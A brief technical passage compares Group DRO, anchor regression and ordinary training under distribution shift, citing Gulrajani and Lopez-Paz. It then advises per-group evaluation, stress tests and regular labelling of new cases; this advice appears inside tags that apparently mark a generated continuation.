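Group DRO and anchor regression depend most on a correct guess about the shift, and their best results come from tests whose designers knew which shift to expect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that each method assumes its own kind of stability between domains and that nobody can test this assumption beforehand. Ordinary training also relies on an untestable assumption, that the distribution will not change.

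When people don't know how the distribution will change, the evidence favours careful ordinary training from a broadly pretrained network, with stress tests for the failures that would matter most. If they know which groups could suffer, they should measure performance on each group separately and consider Group DRO, since average performance can improve while performance on one group gets worse. Regularly labelling a small sample of new cases is useful in both situations, because it can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.
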